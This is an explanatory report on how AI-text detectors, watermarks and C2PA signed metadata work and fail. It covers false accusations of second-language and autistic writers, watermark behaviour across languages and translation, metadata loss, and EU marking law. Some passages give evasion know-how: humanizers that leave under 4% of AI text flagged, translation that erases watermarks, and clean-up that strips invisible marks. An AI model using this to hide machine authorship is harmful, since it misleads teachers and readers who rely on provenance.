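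Individual disputes don't help much either. The Authors Guild describes a Commonwealth prize story, published in the magazine *Granta*, that Pangram labelled as AI-generated. The prize's organisers stood by the story. Unless someone can establish how it was written, the label can't count as either a false positive or a correct detection.

Stowe and colleagues found little effect when they looked at race alone. But among English learners, seven detectors disproportionately flagged non-White pupils and one disproportionately flagged White pupils. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as White or Latino teenagers. Some of those accusations may have come from a teacher's suspicion rather than a detector.

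Chambers and Kelley tested whether a detector flags autistic people more often. They collected about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from 13 forums for autistic people and the rest from 12 general forums with similar personal stories. OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. When they kept only longer posts and cut each to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%.

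That is one extra flagged post in every 200. The difference is statistically significant, but the researchers inferred who was autistic from the forum where they posted. Some of the posts also date from after ChatGPT's release and may contain machine text. The explanation for the TOEFL result doesn't fit here, since posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity, if anything. GPTZero reports no errors on 1,172 essays by pupils with disabilities, but that group covers many conditions besides autism. None of these studies tested a current commercial detector on autistic writers as a group.

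### When a model polishes human writing

In 2023, Liang and colleagues observed that non-native writers might have to use AI to avoid being accused of using it, but this would be a bad strategy with today's detectors.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 306 academic paper abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before the era of large language models. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of them. The researchers then asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve each abstract's prose and make it sound more human. The table shows how often the detectors flagged the edited abstracts. It also includes an earlier test from *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), in which the small model Llama-2-7B made what the paper calls "extremely minor" edits to human texts.

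| Study and text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| *Almost AI, Almost Human*, minimal edits | 43% | 65% |
| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2013–15 | 64% | 38% |
| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2023–25 | 80% | 49% |

The two studies used different detector versions, texts and models, so they don't show which product is safer for someone who has had help. Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, since raising Pangram's from 0.4 to 0.6 on the newer abstracts lowered the share of flagged rewrites only from 85% to 80%.

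GPTZero's "AI" label explicitly includes human text that a model has rewritten, and Gemini did rewrite these abstracts, using a prompt that allowed more than grammar correction. By that standard, the detectors were right to flag them. But a flag doesn't prove that the author didn't do the work, and a university that permits language help but punishes every flag would be punishing permitted conduct.

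The style that detectors flag may also have changed. In 2023, plain vocabulary made a flag more likely. Karr and colleagues found higher scores for abstracts with more long words and more words from a standard academic vocabulary list. They pooled original and rewritten abstracts for this analysis, so the pattern may partly reflect Gemini's frequent use of such words. Pangram also flagged 27% of unedited theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025 but only 2% of chemistry ones, though some of those authors may have used AI without saying so.

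Karr and colleagues did not compare native and non-native writers, so their study does not show whether the small gap on unassisted essays also holds for polished ones. Even a detector that treats both groups alike would flag a larger share of the group that uses a model more often to polish its writing. Suppose 40% of second-language writers and 10% of native speakers have a model polish their drafts, and the detector flags 64% of polished texts and no others. It would flag about 26% of the first group and 6% of the second.

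People can also hide machine writing with a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites text to evade detectors. Karr and colleagues put their AI-written and AI-edited abstracts through one called Undetectable AI, and fewer than 4% were still flagged. The result depends on the humanizer and the detector. When Jabarian and Imas used a different humanizer, StealthGPT, Pangram still caught nearly all long passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. With some combinations of detector and humanizer, a student who openly uses a chatbot to smooth their own draft is more likely to be accused than one who submits a disguised AI-written essay.

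## Watermark false alarms across languages, dialects and assisted writing

A watermark detector compares a text's words with a secret key. It does not measure how fluent or predictable the text is, so the plain vocabulary that led classifiers to flag second-language writers should make no difference.

Suppose a learner writes "The city is very big" and a novelist writes "The city sprawls". If half the vocabulary is green, "big" has a 50% chance of being green after "very", and "sprawls" has the same chance after "city". The chance comes from the provider's random choice of key, which neither writer knows. The same applies to Aaronson's rule. Sander and colleagues give the exact distribution of its score for unmarked text. By their formula, only 1% of unmarked 200-token texts score above about 234, whoever wrote them.

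This guarantee is an average over all possible keys, but a provider uses only one key or a few. Under a single key, "big" after "very" is green in every essay or in none. A person who keeps using the same phrases gets the same scores for them each time, so if those phrases happen to be mostly green, every essay has a higher risk of a false alarm. An investigator who pools the essays could mistake the repeated scores for independent evidence. A wider context window makes this rarer. With a four-token window, only phrases of at least five tokens are sure to repeat a score, though the stock openings of school essays are often that long.

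### How the calculated rate goes wrong

The same problem arises within a single text if the detector counts every repetition of a phrase as new evidence. Suppose a 200-token article mentions a name ten times, and the tokeniser (which splits text into tokens) breaks the name into four pieces. With a one-token window, each of the last three pieces has the same colour at every mention, so three colours determine the colours of 30 tokens. If all three are green, which has a one-in-eight chance, the article has 30 green tokens at these positions instead of the expected 15, and its score rises by 2.1. Counting each combination of window and token only once, as Sander and colleagues do, reduces the effect to about 0.2.

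Tokenisers can make such repetition more common in some languages than in others. They have whole-word tokens mainly for the languages that dominate their training data and split most words in other languages into fragments. Mohamed and Gubri (2025) found in *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?* that as few as 0.13% of the Hebrew words in a dictionary were single tokens.

Splitting words into several tokens also makes genuine watermarks harder to detect. The first tokens of a word largely determine the rest, so the later ones carry almost no signal. If each word takes four tokens, a 400-token passage contains only 100 words.

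A detector trained on examples, such as SynthID-Text's Bayesian detector, can make the result depend on writing style again. If the human examples were all by native speakers, it might treat language learners' writing differently, as the early classifiers did. Anthropic has not published its scoring method, so outsiders can't rule this out for Claude.

People can also trigger a detector by quoting a chatbot's answer, or by copying a paragraph from a website without knowing that a model wrote it. The detector is right about the passage, but a reader may wrongly conclude that a model wrote the rest of the document too. This is more likely with detectors that search for watermarked passages, like Meta's, because they can find a short one in a long human-written document. But they also show where the passage is, so a teacher can check whether it is a quotation.

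Sander and colleagues tested their false-positive calculation on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each, and the measured rate did not exceed the intended one. This is good evidence for encyclopedia prose, but templated school essays and legal documents full of standard clauses need separate tests.

### False alarms and missed marks by language

*Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measured how often detectors flagged unwatermarked text in four languages, using 500 texts per language. The table shows the results at fixed thresholds. In theory, a threshold of 4 on either green-list scheme produces about 3 false alarms in 100,000 texts.

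| Watermark and threshold | English | Arabic | Indonesian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list with a one-token window, score of 4 | 0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| One fixed green list, score of 4 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 12.4% |
| X-SIR, based on meaning, score of 0.2 | 29.8% | 8.4% | 1.0% | 3.4% |

The fixed green list has the largest gap between theory and measurement because it has no context window. A common word is either green everywhere or nowhere, so its repeated uses are not independent. Suppose a 200-token text contains ten common tokens eight times each and 120 other tokens once each. The standard deviation of the green-token count across keys is then about 1.95 times what it would be under the formula. A score of 4 is therefore about as likely as a score of 2 would be under the formula, and roughly 2% of such texts would reach it by chance.

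With a different key, another language might have had the most false alarms. The 12.4% rate is therefore evidence against using a fixed green list with the standard formula, but not that watermarks are generally biased against Chinese. X-SIR, a watermark designed to survive translation, had its highest false alarm rate in English. Its threshold of 0.2 was not calculated from the scores expected by chance, and raising it to 0.3 reduced the English rate from 29.8% to 4.2%.

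A stricter threshold can reduce detection much more in one language than in another. When Al Ghanim and colleagues raised the threshold for the windowed green list from 4 to 5, the detection rate stayed at 99.8% for watermarked English text but fell from 96.6% to 86.2% for watermarked Indonesian text.

These differences don't come from language alone. Al Ghanim and colleagues used one model for Arabic and another for Chinese and Indonesian, and each model has its own tokeniser. The unmarked texts also appear to be model output, which may be more repetitive than human writing.

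*Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared marked text with human writing. It tested nine watermarks on encyclopedia and news text in English, Chinese, Korean, Japanese, German and Arabic, using a different small model for each language. At a false-positive rate of 5%, SynthID-Text's detector found at least 98% of marked texts in every setting except German news, where it found 95%.

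Park and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language and type of text, so that exactly 5% of the human texts in each would be flagged. Their results show that detection can work well in all six languages, but can't show whether a single threshold would wrongly flag more people in one language than in another. The researchers also warn that a provider would have to calibrate its detector for other kinds of human writing.

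Settings can also affect languages differently, so Li told 樊 that textGrain's entropy budget would need retuning for Chinese. A poorly chosen budget would mainly cause missed watermarks or repetitive answers rather than false alarms, because it does not affect the scores of unmarked text.

*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a test in which a model reworded Wikipedia paragraphs and added a watermark. At the same strength of detection, the Spanish, French and Russian texts lost more meaning than the English ones. Part of the difference may come from the software that measured meaning, which is probably most accurate in English.

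None of these tests reports separate results for dialects such as Nigerian or Indian English, African American English, or regional varieties of Arabic. In theory, a dialect should not raise the false-positive rate if the detector counts repeated phrases only once. But unusual spellings may split into more tokens, and a detector trained on standard prose may handle them badly.

A provider could run an inexpensive basic check of its detector's false-positive rate in a dialect by testing it on 1,000 human-written texts at its normal threshold. The detector should flag about 10 texts if the rate is 1% and about 20 if it is 2%, a difference that would usually be noticeable. Checking a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take hundreds of thousands of texts.

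### Translation as an edit

Translation replaces nearly every word, so it damages a token-based watermark more than most other edits do. In *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had two models write watermarked 200-token answers in English, then had GPT-3.5 translate them into Chinese, Japanese, French and German. For the three watermarks tested, scores after translation differed from the original scores by 84–98% on average, so little of the signal remained. Answers that scored high before translation were hardly more likely than others to score high afterwards.

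The watermarks survived no better in French and German than in Chinese and Japanese, even though French and German are much closer to English. A green list contains particular tokens, and the French word for "house" is a different token from the English one, however similar the grammars are.

He and colleagues also tested answers that a model wrote in Chinese and GPT-3.5 translated into English. The AUC for the green-list watermark was only 0.61. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC finds about 3% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate.

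X-SIR, which He and colleagues designed as a remedy, gives words with the same meaning in different languages the same colour. Mohamed and Gubri extended this idea to 17 languages and applied it to an ordinary green-list watermark to make X-KGW. They had the model Aya-23-8B write watermarked English text, translated it with Google Translate, and measured detection at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Languages of the translations | X-SIR | X-KGW |
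|---|---|---|
| French, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese | 15.8% | 31.1% |
| Polish, Dutch, Russian, Hindi, Korean, Japanese | 12.6% | 26.0% |
| Bengali, Persian, Vietnamese, Hebrew, Ukrainian, Tamil | 10.9% | 22.4% |

Even in the best group, the detectors missed more than two thirds of the translated texts. The lowest detection rate was 4.9%, for X-SIR in Tamil. Mohamed and Gubri attribute the decline to the tokenisers. X-SIR can group "house" with its translation only if both words are single tokens. Watermarks survived translation less well when the tokeniser contained fewer whole words of the target language.

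Their own remedy, STEAM, translates a suspect text back into as many as 20 languages, chosen from 133 candidates, and keeps the highest score. Back-translation restores some of the original words, and detection was on average 37 percentage points higher than with the grouping methods. The threshold has to allow for the repeated attempts, because if the 20 scores were independent and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, an unmarked text would have an 18% chance of at least one.

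Many people who remove a watermark by translating a text are not trying to hide anything. The published version of *Evaluating the Robustness and Accuracy of Text Watermarking Under Real-World Cross-Lingual Manipulations* (Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a course in which the professor sets questions in English but accepts answers in the students' own language. A student who asks a chatbot in English and translates the reply may lose the watermark without knowing it existed. A classmate who copies the English reply unchanged keeps the watermark, so only the classmate is likely to be caught, even though both answers were machine-written.

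Translation can also add a watermark if the translating model watermarks its output. When Claude translates an answer by Gemini, the text probably loses most of Google's watermark and gains Anthropic's.

### Correct detections that readers misread

Claude marks its translations, so a student who writes an essay in Korean and has Claude translate it into English submits marked text. A detector that reports the mark is correct, but a teacher who concludes that Claude wrote the essay is wrong about who did the thinking.

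OpenAI raised a similar concern in August 2024, warning that a text watermark could "stigmatize" the use of AI as a writing aid by people whose first language is not English (BetaNews, *OpenAI is developing a tool*). Its concern was that watermarking most affects the people who use AI most for help with language, even when every detection is correct. OpenAI's method had a low false-positive rate on individual texts, according to The Decoder (2024).

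The same issue came up two years later, when Anthropic announced its watermark. In The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026), critics objected that the mark would appear in text that Claude had only corrected. Simon Smith of the health agency Klick asked whether correcting a text's grammar would be enough to get it flagged as AI-written. The investor Bill Gurley objected that Anthropic would be "judge, jury, and prosecutor" if only it could read the mark.

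Anthropic replied that proofreading leaves "very little (if anything)" for the watermark to attach to, but 樊's article says OpenAI marks text even if its model polishes only a sentence or two. Both claims can be true, because a model may leave a trace too weak for a detector to find.

OpenAI's published figures roughly indicate how much of a text a model must rewrite before the mark becomes detectable. Its detector found the mark in 92% of 400-token passages at a 1% false-positive rate. The estimates below assume that scores follow a bell curve, that the signal grows in proportion to the share of words the model chose, and that those words carry as much signal as in text the model wrote alone.

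| Share of words the model chose | Chance of detection, 400 tokens | Chance of detection, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 13% |
| 30% | 11% | 89% |
| 50% | 32% | over 99% |

If the same holds for Claude, Anthropic's reply is convincing for a proofread email, but less so for a thesis chapter in which Claude has smoothed every sentence. The reply does not help people whose work Claude has translated or summarised because, as Anthropic acknowledges, translations and summaries can carry a watermark even though the ideas came from someone else.

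A watermark on translated or polished text is useful for some purposes. The developer Donn Felker, quoted in The Next Web, points out that watermarks help companies avoid training models on their own output. A company that filters its training data this way has reason to exclude a machine translation, even if a person wrote the original. But it is unfair for a school or employer to treat the watermark as proof of misconduct.

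Gurley's objection is still partly valid. Anthropic now gives schools and some other organisations access to its detector, but an accused student generally can't run it independently. The student may have to rely on drafts, notes and the original-language version to show how the text was written.

### How many flags would be wrong

A low false-positive rate can still produce many wrong accusations if most of the texts are human-written. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays of 400 tokens each for one model's watermark, and that model wrote 1,000 of them. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector wrongly flags 90 of the other 9,000. At OpenAI's 92% detection rate, it also correctly flags 920 of the model's essays, so 90 of the 1,010 flags, or about 9%, are wrong.

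If the students have replaced a quarter of the words in all the machine-written essays with synonyms, detection falls to 17%. The detector then finds only 170 of these essays but still wrongly flags 90 others, so 35% of its 260 flags are wrong. Each flag is weaker evidence because editing has removed most of the correct flags while the number of false ones has stayed the same.

Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% reduces the wrong flags to 9, but the stricter threshold also misses more marked essays. If scores follow a bell curve, detection falls from 92% to about 74% for unedited essays and from 17% to about 4% for edited ones. Without that drop in detection, 9 of 929 flags would be wrong for unedited essays and 9 of 179 for edited ones.

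| False-positive rate | Machine-written essays | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | unedited | 920 | 90 | 9% |
| 1% | edited | 170 | 90 | 35% |
| 0.1% | unedited | about 740 | 9 | 1% |
| 0.1% | edited | about 43 | 9 | 17% |

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common machine writing is. If the model wrote only 100 of the 10,000 essays and nobody edited them, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would produce 92 correct flags and 99 wrong ones. The risk to an individual student also grows with each essay. At that rate, a student who submits 20 unaided essays has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, if the results are independent.

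A stricter threshold does much less to protect people who broke no rule but whose text carries a real watermark. Suppose that 500 of the 9,000 other students wrote their essays in their first language and had the same model translate them, as the rules allowed. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector flags 920 unedited machine-written essays, 460 translated ones and 85 that have no watermark. About 37% of the flagged students have broken no rule. At 0.1%, the share is still about 34%, because nearly all of the flagged students who followed the rules have a real watermark in their essays.

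樊 recommends using a detection only as a reason to start a human review. For the 500 students in this example, reviewers would have to find out what help they had and whether the rules allowed it, which no threshold can determine.

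## Signed metadata for text and how it is lost

A watermark can show that a model probably chose some of the words, but not what help the writer had or how the finished text read. Signed metadata can hold this information. For example, a newspaper can attach a record of the program used, the date and any use of AI to an article. Anyone can check the record without a secret key, but it is hard to keep the record attached to the text.

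### What a signed record contains

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that grew out of projects by Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, maintains the C2PA standard. Under the specification published by C2PA (2026), software creates a Content Credential in four steps:

1. It lists statements about the file, such as which program created it, what edits followed and whether AI generated the content.
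2. It computes a hash of the file, a short number that identifies its exact content, and adds it to the list.
3. It combines references to these statements into a claim and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It adds a certificate, in which a recognised authority confirms who holds that key, and attaches everything to the file.

A common type of hash has 256 bits, so the chance that an altered file happens to match the original's hash is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Unlike watermark detection, comparing hashes needs no threshold and produces practically no accidental false positives.

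The hash can't cover the record that contains it, so the software skips those bytes. It may also skip ordinary metadata, such as an unverified user name. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) calls this "weak file integrity", because someone can change the skipped parts without causing the check to fail.

According to a C2PA white paper (2025), the certificates use the same technology as secure websites and signed PDFs. Checking software trusts a certificate if it traces back to an authority on a trust list. C2PA's default list, introduced in 2024, is meant for certificates issued to hardware and software. A successful check may therefore identify the program that signed an article but not the newspaper that published it, unless the checker also uses a list that includes newspapers.

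Suppose a town council publishes a signed PDF with the sentence "The tap water is not safe to drink". The result of a check depends on what has happened to the file since:

| What happened | What the software finds | What it can report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the file | valid signature, matching hash, trusted certificate | the named signer signed exactly this file |
| Someone deleted "not" | valid signature, but the hash doesn't match | the file has changed since signing |
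| Someone changed the date in the record | invalid signature | the record is not as the signer left it |
| Someone signed a fake notice with their own certificate | valid signature, matching hash, unknown certificate | the file is intact, but the signer is not on the trust list |
| Someone removed the record | no record | nothing about the file's origin |

Correcting a typing error causes the same mismatch as deleting "not". An editor whose software supports the standard can avoid this by adding a new signed record that refers to the old one, so the file keeps a history of its versions. The check also doesn't test whether the notice is true, so an intact file passes even if the council was wrong about the water.

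### Documents, web pages and plain text

A PDF can store a record alongside its pages. Version 1.4 of the standard, from November 2023, added support for ZIP-based formats, including Word documents, OpenDocument files and EPUB e-books. A plain text file has no separate place for a record because it contains only characters.

C2PA announced support for plain text in version 2.3, dated December 2025. The method uses variation selectors, invisible characters that normally choose between two forms of the character before them, such as a coloured and a black-and-white emoji. The Unicode character standard has 256 of them, enough to represent every value of a byte, so software can turn each byte of the signed record into one invisible character and add the sequence to the end of the text. A record of 5,000 bytes would become 5,000 hidden characters, more than five times the number of visible characters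 in a 150-word email.

C2PA chose Unicode's variation selectors because ordinary programs should keep them when someone copies and pastes the text. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a note to the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the scheme breaks Unicode's rules for these characters, but concede that it is unlikely to interfere with searching or display.

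Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes two other methods that version 2.4 offers. The software can put the record, or a link to it, in a comment in source code or Markdown, or in the header of a web page. Encypher wrote the text part of the standard and sells signing services, so it has an interest in the standard's success. The latest version, 2.5, came out on 9 October 2026 and covers plain text, web pages, structured formats such as Markdown and RSS feeds, PDFs and office files.

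Files often lack signed metadata even when their format supports it. If someone asks Claude for a press release and a chart, Anthropic attaches a Content Credential to the chart when it is delivered as a supported file, while the press release in the chat window carries only a watermark. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, a free web page that reads the credential in the user's browser, lists PNG, JPG and SVG as examples of supported files and doesn't mention PDF or Word documents. The credential identifies Claude but not the user. A screenshot of the chart doesn't keep the credential, and Anthropic describes no image watermark to replace it.

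### How ordinary use removes the record

People can lose a record without meaning to, and what they lose depends on where the software stored it:

| Action | Record inside a PDF or office file | Record in invisible characters |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole text | lost | can survive |
| Copying one paragraph | lost | lost, or fails the check |
| Converting to another format | usually lost | depends on the converter |
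| Editing and re-saving in a program that doesn't support C2PA | lost, or fails the check | lost, or fails the check |
| Taking a screenshot, printing or retyping | lost | lost |
| Cleaning up the text | fails the check if the file changes | lost if the software deletes invisible characters |
| Uploading to a platform | lost if the platform rebuilds the file | depends on the platform |

The plain-text record works only when people pass the text on complete and unchanged. It comes at the end, so someone who copies only the opening paragraph leaves it behind. Someone who copies only the last paragraph takes the record along, but the hash covers the whole text and no longer matches. Pasting two signed texts into one document leaves two records, which Encypher's software treats as an error. The check can also fail if an email program turns straight quotation marks into curly ones.

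In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025) posted 130 invisible characters on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub and copied them back, and all 130 survived. They ran the test for another purpose, which was to find out whether a developer had trained a model on someone's documents.

PDFs were much less reliable. The researchers recovered only 20 of the 130 characters from a PDF in which they stayed invisible, and only 2 with a different font. When they copied the text from a PDF viewer, 19 of the 20 survived in Chrome, 6 in Acrobat Reader and none in Firefox. Among chatbots asked to repeat a text exactly, DeepSeek returned all 130 characters and ChatGPT returned 32.

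The 130 characters tested did not include variation selectors, so these results don't show that C2PA's records survive on the same websites. The test did include the character that C2PA places just before a record. That character survived on all four sites, but the clean-up software for the Pile, a large collection of training text, deleted it.

Messaging apps and social networks often remove spaces at the end of a message, and *Innamark* (2025) found that this broke two older methods of hiding data there. Variation selectors don't count as spaces, so trimming alone should leave C2PA's record in place, but a more thorough clean-up may delete it. Developers of security software have good reason to remove invisible characters, because attackers use them to hide instructions in program code. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied marks made of invisible and lookalike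 characters in 40 language varieties and found that Unicode's own clean-up methods, applied together, erased the marks in all of them.

Users may also delete hidden characters because they distrust them. In April 2025, the education company Rumi found unusual narrow spaces in long answers from two OpenAI models, and people took them for a secret watermark. OpenAI said the spaces were a side effect of training.

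### What audits of platforms measured

The available audits measure how often platforms strip records from images and videos. None of them covers PDFs, office files or signed plain text.

In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a Content Credential to eight social platforms, and none of them preserved the credential. The test used only one video, but the platforms handled it as they would any other user's upload.

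Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran a broader test in September 2026. They made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, in 59 uploads. They downloaded the files where they could and found that the platforms had removed most of the original signals, though the paper gives no percentage. The main exceptions were signals that Google's and OpenAI's checkers could still detect, presumably watermarks in the images themselves. TikTok consistently added its own signed records.

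The study's best-known figure, 61%, is the share of uploads that the platforms labelled as AI-generated, and it doesn't measure how often they stripped metadata. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 uploads, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. In an earlier test in 2026, the news site Indicator found that YouTube labelled about half of the AI-generated uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%.

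A platform can read a file's provenance record, label the post and then discard the record. Users of that platform still see the label, but someone who downloads the file and posts it elsewhere passes it on without the record. A platform that displays text has even less reason to keep the original file, because it needs only the words.

### Finding a lost record again

C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record in an online repository, which its implementation guidance describes as useful for formats that can't hold a record. If a file arrives without its record, the checking software can find the stored copy by looking in the content for a watermark that contains the record's number. It can also use a fingerprint, a description of the content that, unlike a hash, stays similar when the content changes a little.

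In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) recommend combining a signed record with a watermark that links back to it. They consider this the best way to get reliable results for images, audio and video, but warn that text watermarks may not be robust enough for many uses.

Text also has little room for a record number. Numbering a trillion records takes 40 bits, whereas an ordinary watermark only has to show that it is present. Suppose each unedited token reliably carries one bit, the watermark has a four-token context window, and someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random. About 24% of positions keep their mark and the rest become coin tosses, so each position gives the correct bit 62% of the time. The information left per token is then

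1 − H ≈ 0.04 bits,

where H is the entropy of a choice with odds of 62 to 38. Even with perfect error correction, recovering the 40 bits would take nearly 1,000 tokens.

Claude's watermark can't currently be used to recover a text's lost provenance record, because Anthropic puts no information about the user or the conversation into it. A watermark that gave every answer its own number could make recovery possible, but it would also reduce users' privacy somewhat by letting the provider trace an anonymous text to an account.

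Invisible and lookalike characters can hold far more data. Nemecek and colleagues calculate that they can carry up to 7.09 bits per visible character in English and 2.14 in Khmer, so a 40-bit number would fit into 6 characters of English or 19 of Khmer. But such marks are easy to erase, and some languages lose more than others. The researchers modelled a worst case in which copying deletes every invisible character and leaves only the lookalikes. A detector that also has the original text then needs about 2 characters of English or Persian to find the mark but 93 of Lao, because few Unicode characters look like Lao letters.

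Signed metadata and a watermark can also contradict each other. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, produced images with a valid record of human authorship and a watermark that identified them as AI-generated. Both checks succeeded because neither took account of the other. The same could happen with text if someone pastes Claude's answer into a document and signs it as their own work. A check of the signature alone would miss the conflict.

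### Searching the provider's logs

In 2023, Krishna and colleagues proposed detecting paraphrased AI text by searching the provider's stored outputs, which requires no mark in the text. They turned each stored text into a list of numbers representing its content and looked for the closest match to a suspect passage. With 15 million stored texts, the search found 80–97% of paraphrased passages and wrongly matched 1% of human-written passages.

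Large services produce far more text than the 15 million texts in the experiment. A provider that generates a billion answers a day would produce that many in about 22 minutes. Storing 768 four-byte numbers for each answer would take about 3 terabytes a day, or more than 1,100 a year, not including the answers themselves.

A larger store also produces more accidental matches. If an unrelated text has a one-in-a-trillion chance of resembling any given stored answer too closely, its chance of a false match is 0.1% after one day and about 31% after a year. The provider would have to require a closer resemblance as the store grows, and would then miss more heavily paraphrased texts. Young and colleagues similarly find fingerprints for images, audio and video too costly at scale and not reliable enough for public verdicts, but valuable to investigators who examine individual cases by hand.

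Deleting the conversations and keeping only the numbers would save space but would not fully solve the privacy problem. Someone who already has a text could still confirm that it passed through the chatbot. An employer could test an anonymous complaint this way, and the provider might be able to link the match to an account.

A match also doesn't show who wrote the text first. The store will contain essays that people wrote themselves and had a model proofread, and anyone can add a stranger's article by asking the chatbot to repeat it. But if the article was published before the chatbot's answer, that answer can't have been its source.

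### What metadata can prove

Metadata works best for people who want to keep it. The council in the earlier example has good reason to publish its notice as a signed file, and a resident who downloads it from the council's website can check that nobody has changed it. This check can safely be open to everyone, whereas wide access to a watermark detector helps forgers. Young and colleagues recommend signed records for genuine transcripts and documents as well as photographs.

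A signed record can also include a trusted time stamp, which proves that a text existed by a certain date. A student who stamps each draft of an essay has evidence of how it developed, and can't easily invent that evidence after an accusation. But time stamps can't show that the student wrote the drafts without help, since the student could paste in a chatbot's answer and sign the result. The signature proves who signed the text, but readers must still decide whether to trust the signer's account of how it was written.

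A missing record is very weak evidence that a person wrote the text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip the record, and that readers can infer nothing about origin from its absence. Suppose half of the texts on a website are machine-written and 10% of those still carry a record of AI use. A text without a record then has a 47% chance of being machine-written, only slightly below the 50% for all texts on the site.

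The reverse mistake is to distrust all unsigned text. Many honest writers have no signing software, and a whistleblower has good reason not to use it. Young and colleagues warn that people may come to discredit genuine material because it has no provenance record.

A missing record is stronger evidence of a fake when the publisher is known to sign everything. If a council signs all its notices and 90% of the copies reach residents with the record intact, a fake notice is ten times as likely as a genuine one to arrive unsigned. But if residents share notices through an app that strips every record, genuine and fake notices both arrive unsigned, so a missing record doesn't help residents distinguish them.

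## What the law demands in the European Union, California and China

A company that offers a chatbot in the European Union must by law mark the chatbot's text. California and China also have laws on marking AI-generated content, but California's does not cover text, and China's relies mainly on labels that readers can see.

### Article 50(2) of the AI Act

Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the text, images, audio and video their systems produce in a machine-readable format, and to ensure that people can detect the content as AI-generated. A provider that marks its text but offers no detector breaks the law. The methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

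The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define the four requirements:

- **Effective:** the provider can detect its own marks, and people can use the result to tell its AI content from other content.
- **Reliable:** detection is accurate under normal conditions, across all the kinds of content that the system produces.
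- **Robust:** detection stays accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- **Interoperable:** detection works across companies and systems, whatever marking technique each provider uses.

The Commission treats technical feasibility as an objective matter, so a provider can't use its own lack of skill as an excuse. However, it doesn't have to use a method that nobody has yet developed or brought to market. "State of the art" means accepted good practice rather than the latest experimental methods, but providers must update their marks as that practice improves.

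Google has released its text watermark as open-source software, according to InfoQ (2026), which makes it hard for any provider to argue that it can't watermark text at all. But in tests by Luan and colleagues, a recent watermark was still detectable in fewer than 10% of paraphrased answers, so a provider whose watermark fails in the same way can argue that nothing better is available. That argument will no longer hold if a method that survives paraphrasing becomes accepted practice.

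The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems that came onto the EU market from that day had to comply at once. Older systems had until 2 December to add marks and detectors, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amending regulation that granted this extension appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline. Text generated before 2 August needs no mark.

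A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is therefore €600 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000. Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, mentions fines of up to €35 million, but that is the Act's limit for banned practices, such as apps that undress people in photographs.

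National authorities enforce the rule, except that the Commission's AI Office supervises companies whose systems run on their own general-purpose models, as ChatGPT and Claude do. Anyone can file a complaint.

### Editing that the Act exempts

A provider doesn't have to mark text if its system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user supplied. There is also an exception for law enforcement. In January 2026, Puccetti noted that the Act doesn't define assistive use. Six months later, the European Commission gave examples:

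| No mark required | Mark required |
|---|---|
| correcting grammar and spelling | summarising a text |
| minor polishing of style | rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| translating a text | generating new text |
| transcribing a conversation | mixing generated passages into human writing |

The exemption depends on what the system did to the text. If a chatbot both writes and proofreads, the company must mark the text the chatbot writes but may leave its corrections unmarked. The watermarking software would have to determine from each request which rule applies. A mistake could leave text unmarked that the law covers, so marking everything is simpler and safer for the company.

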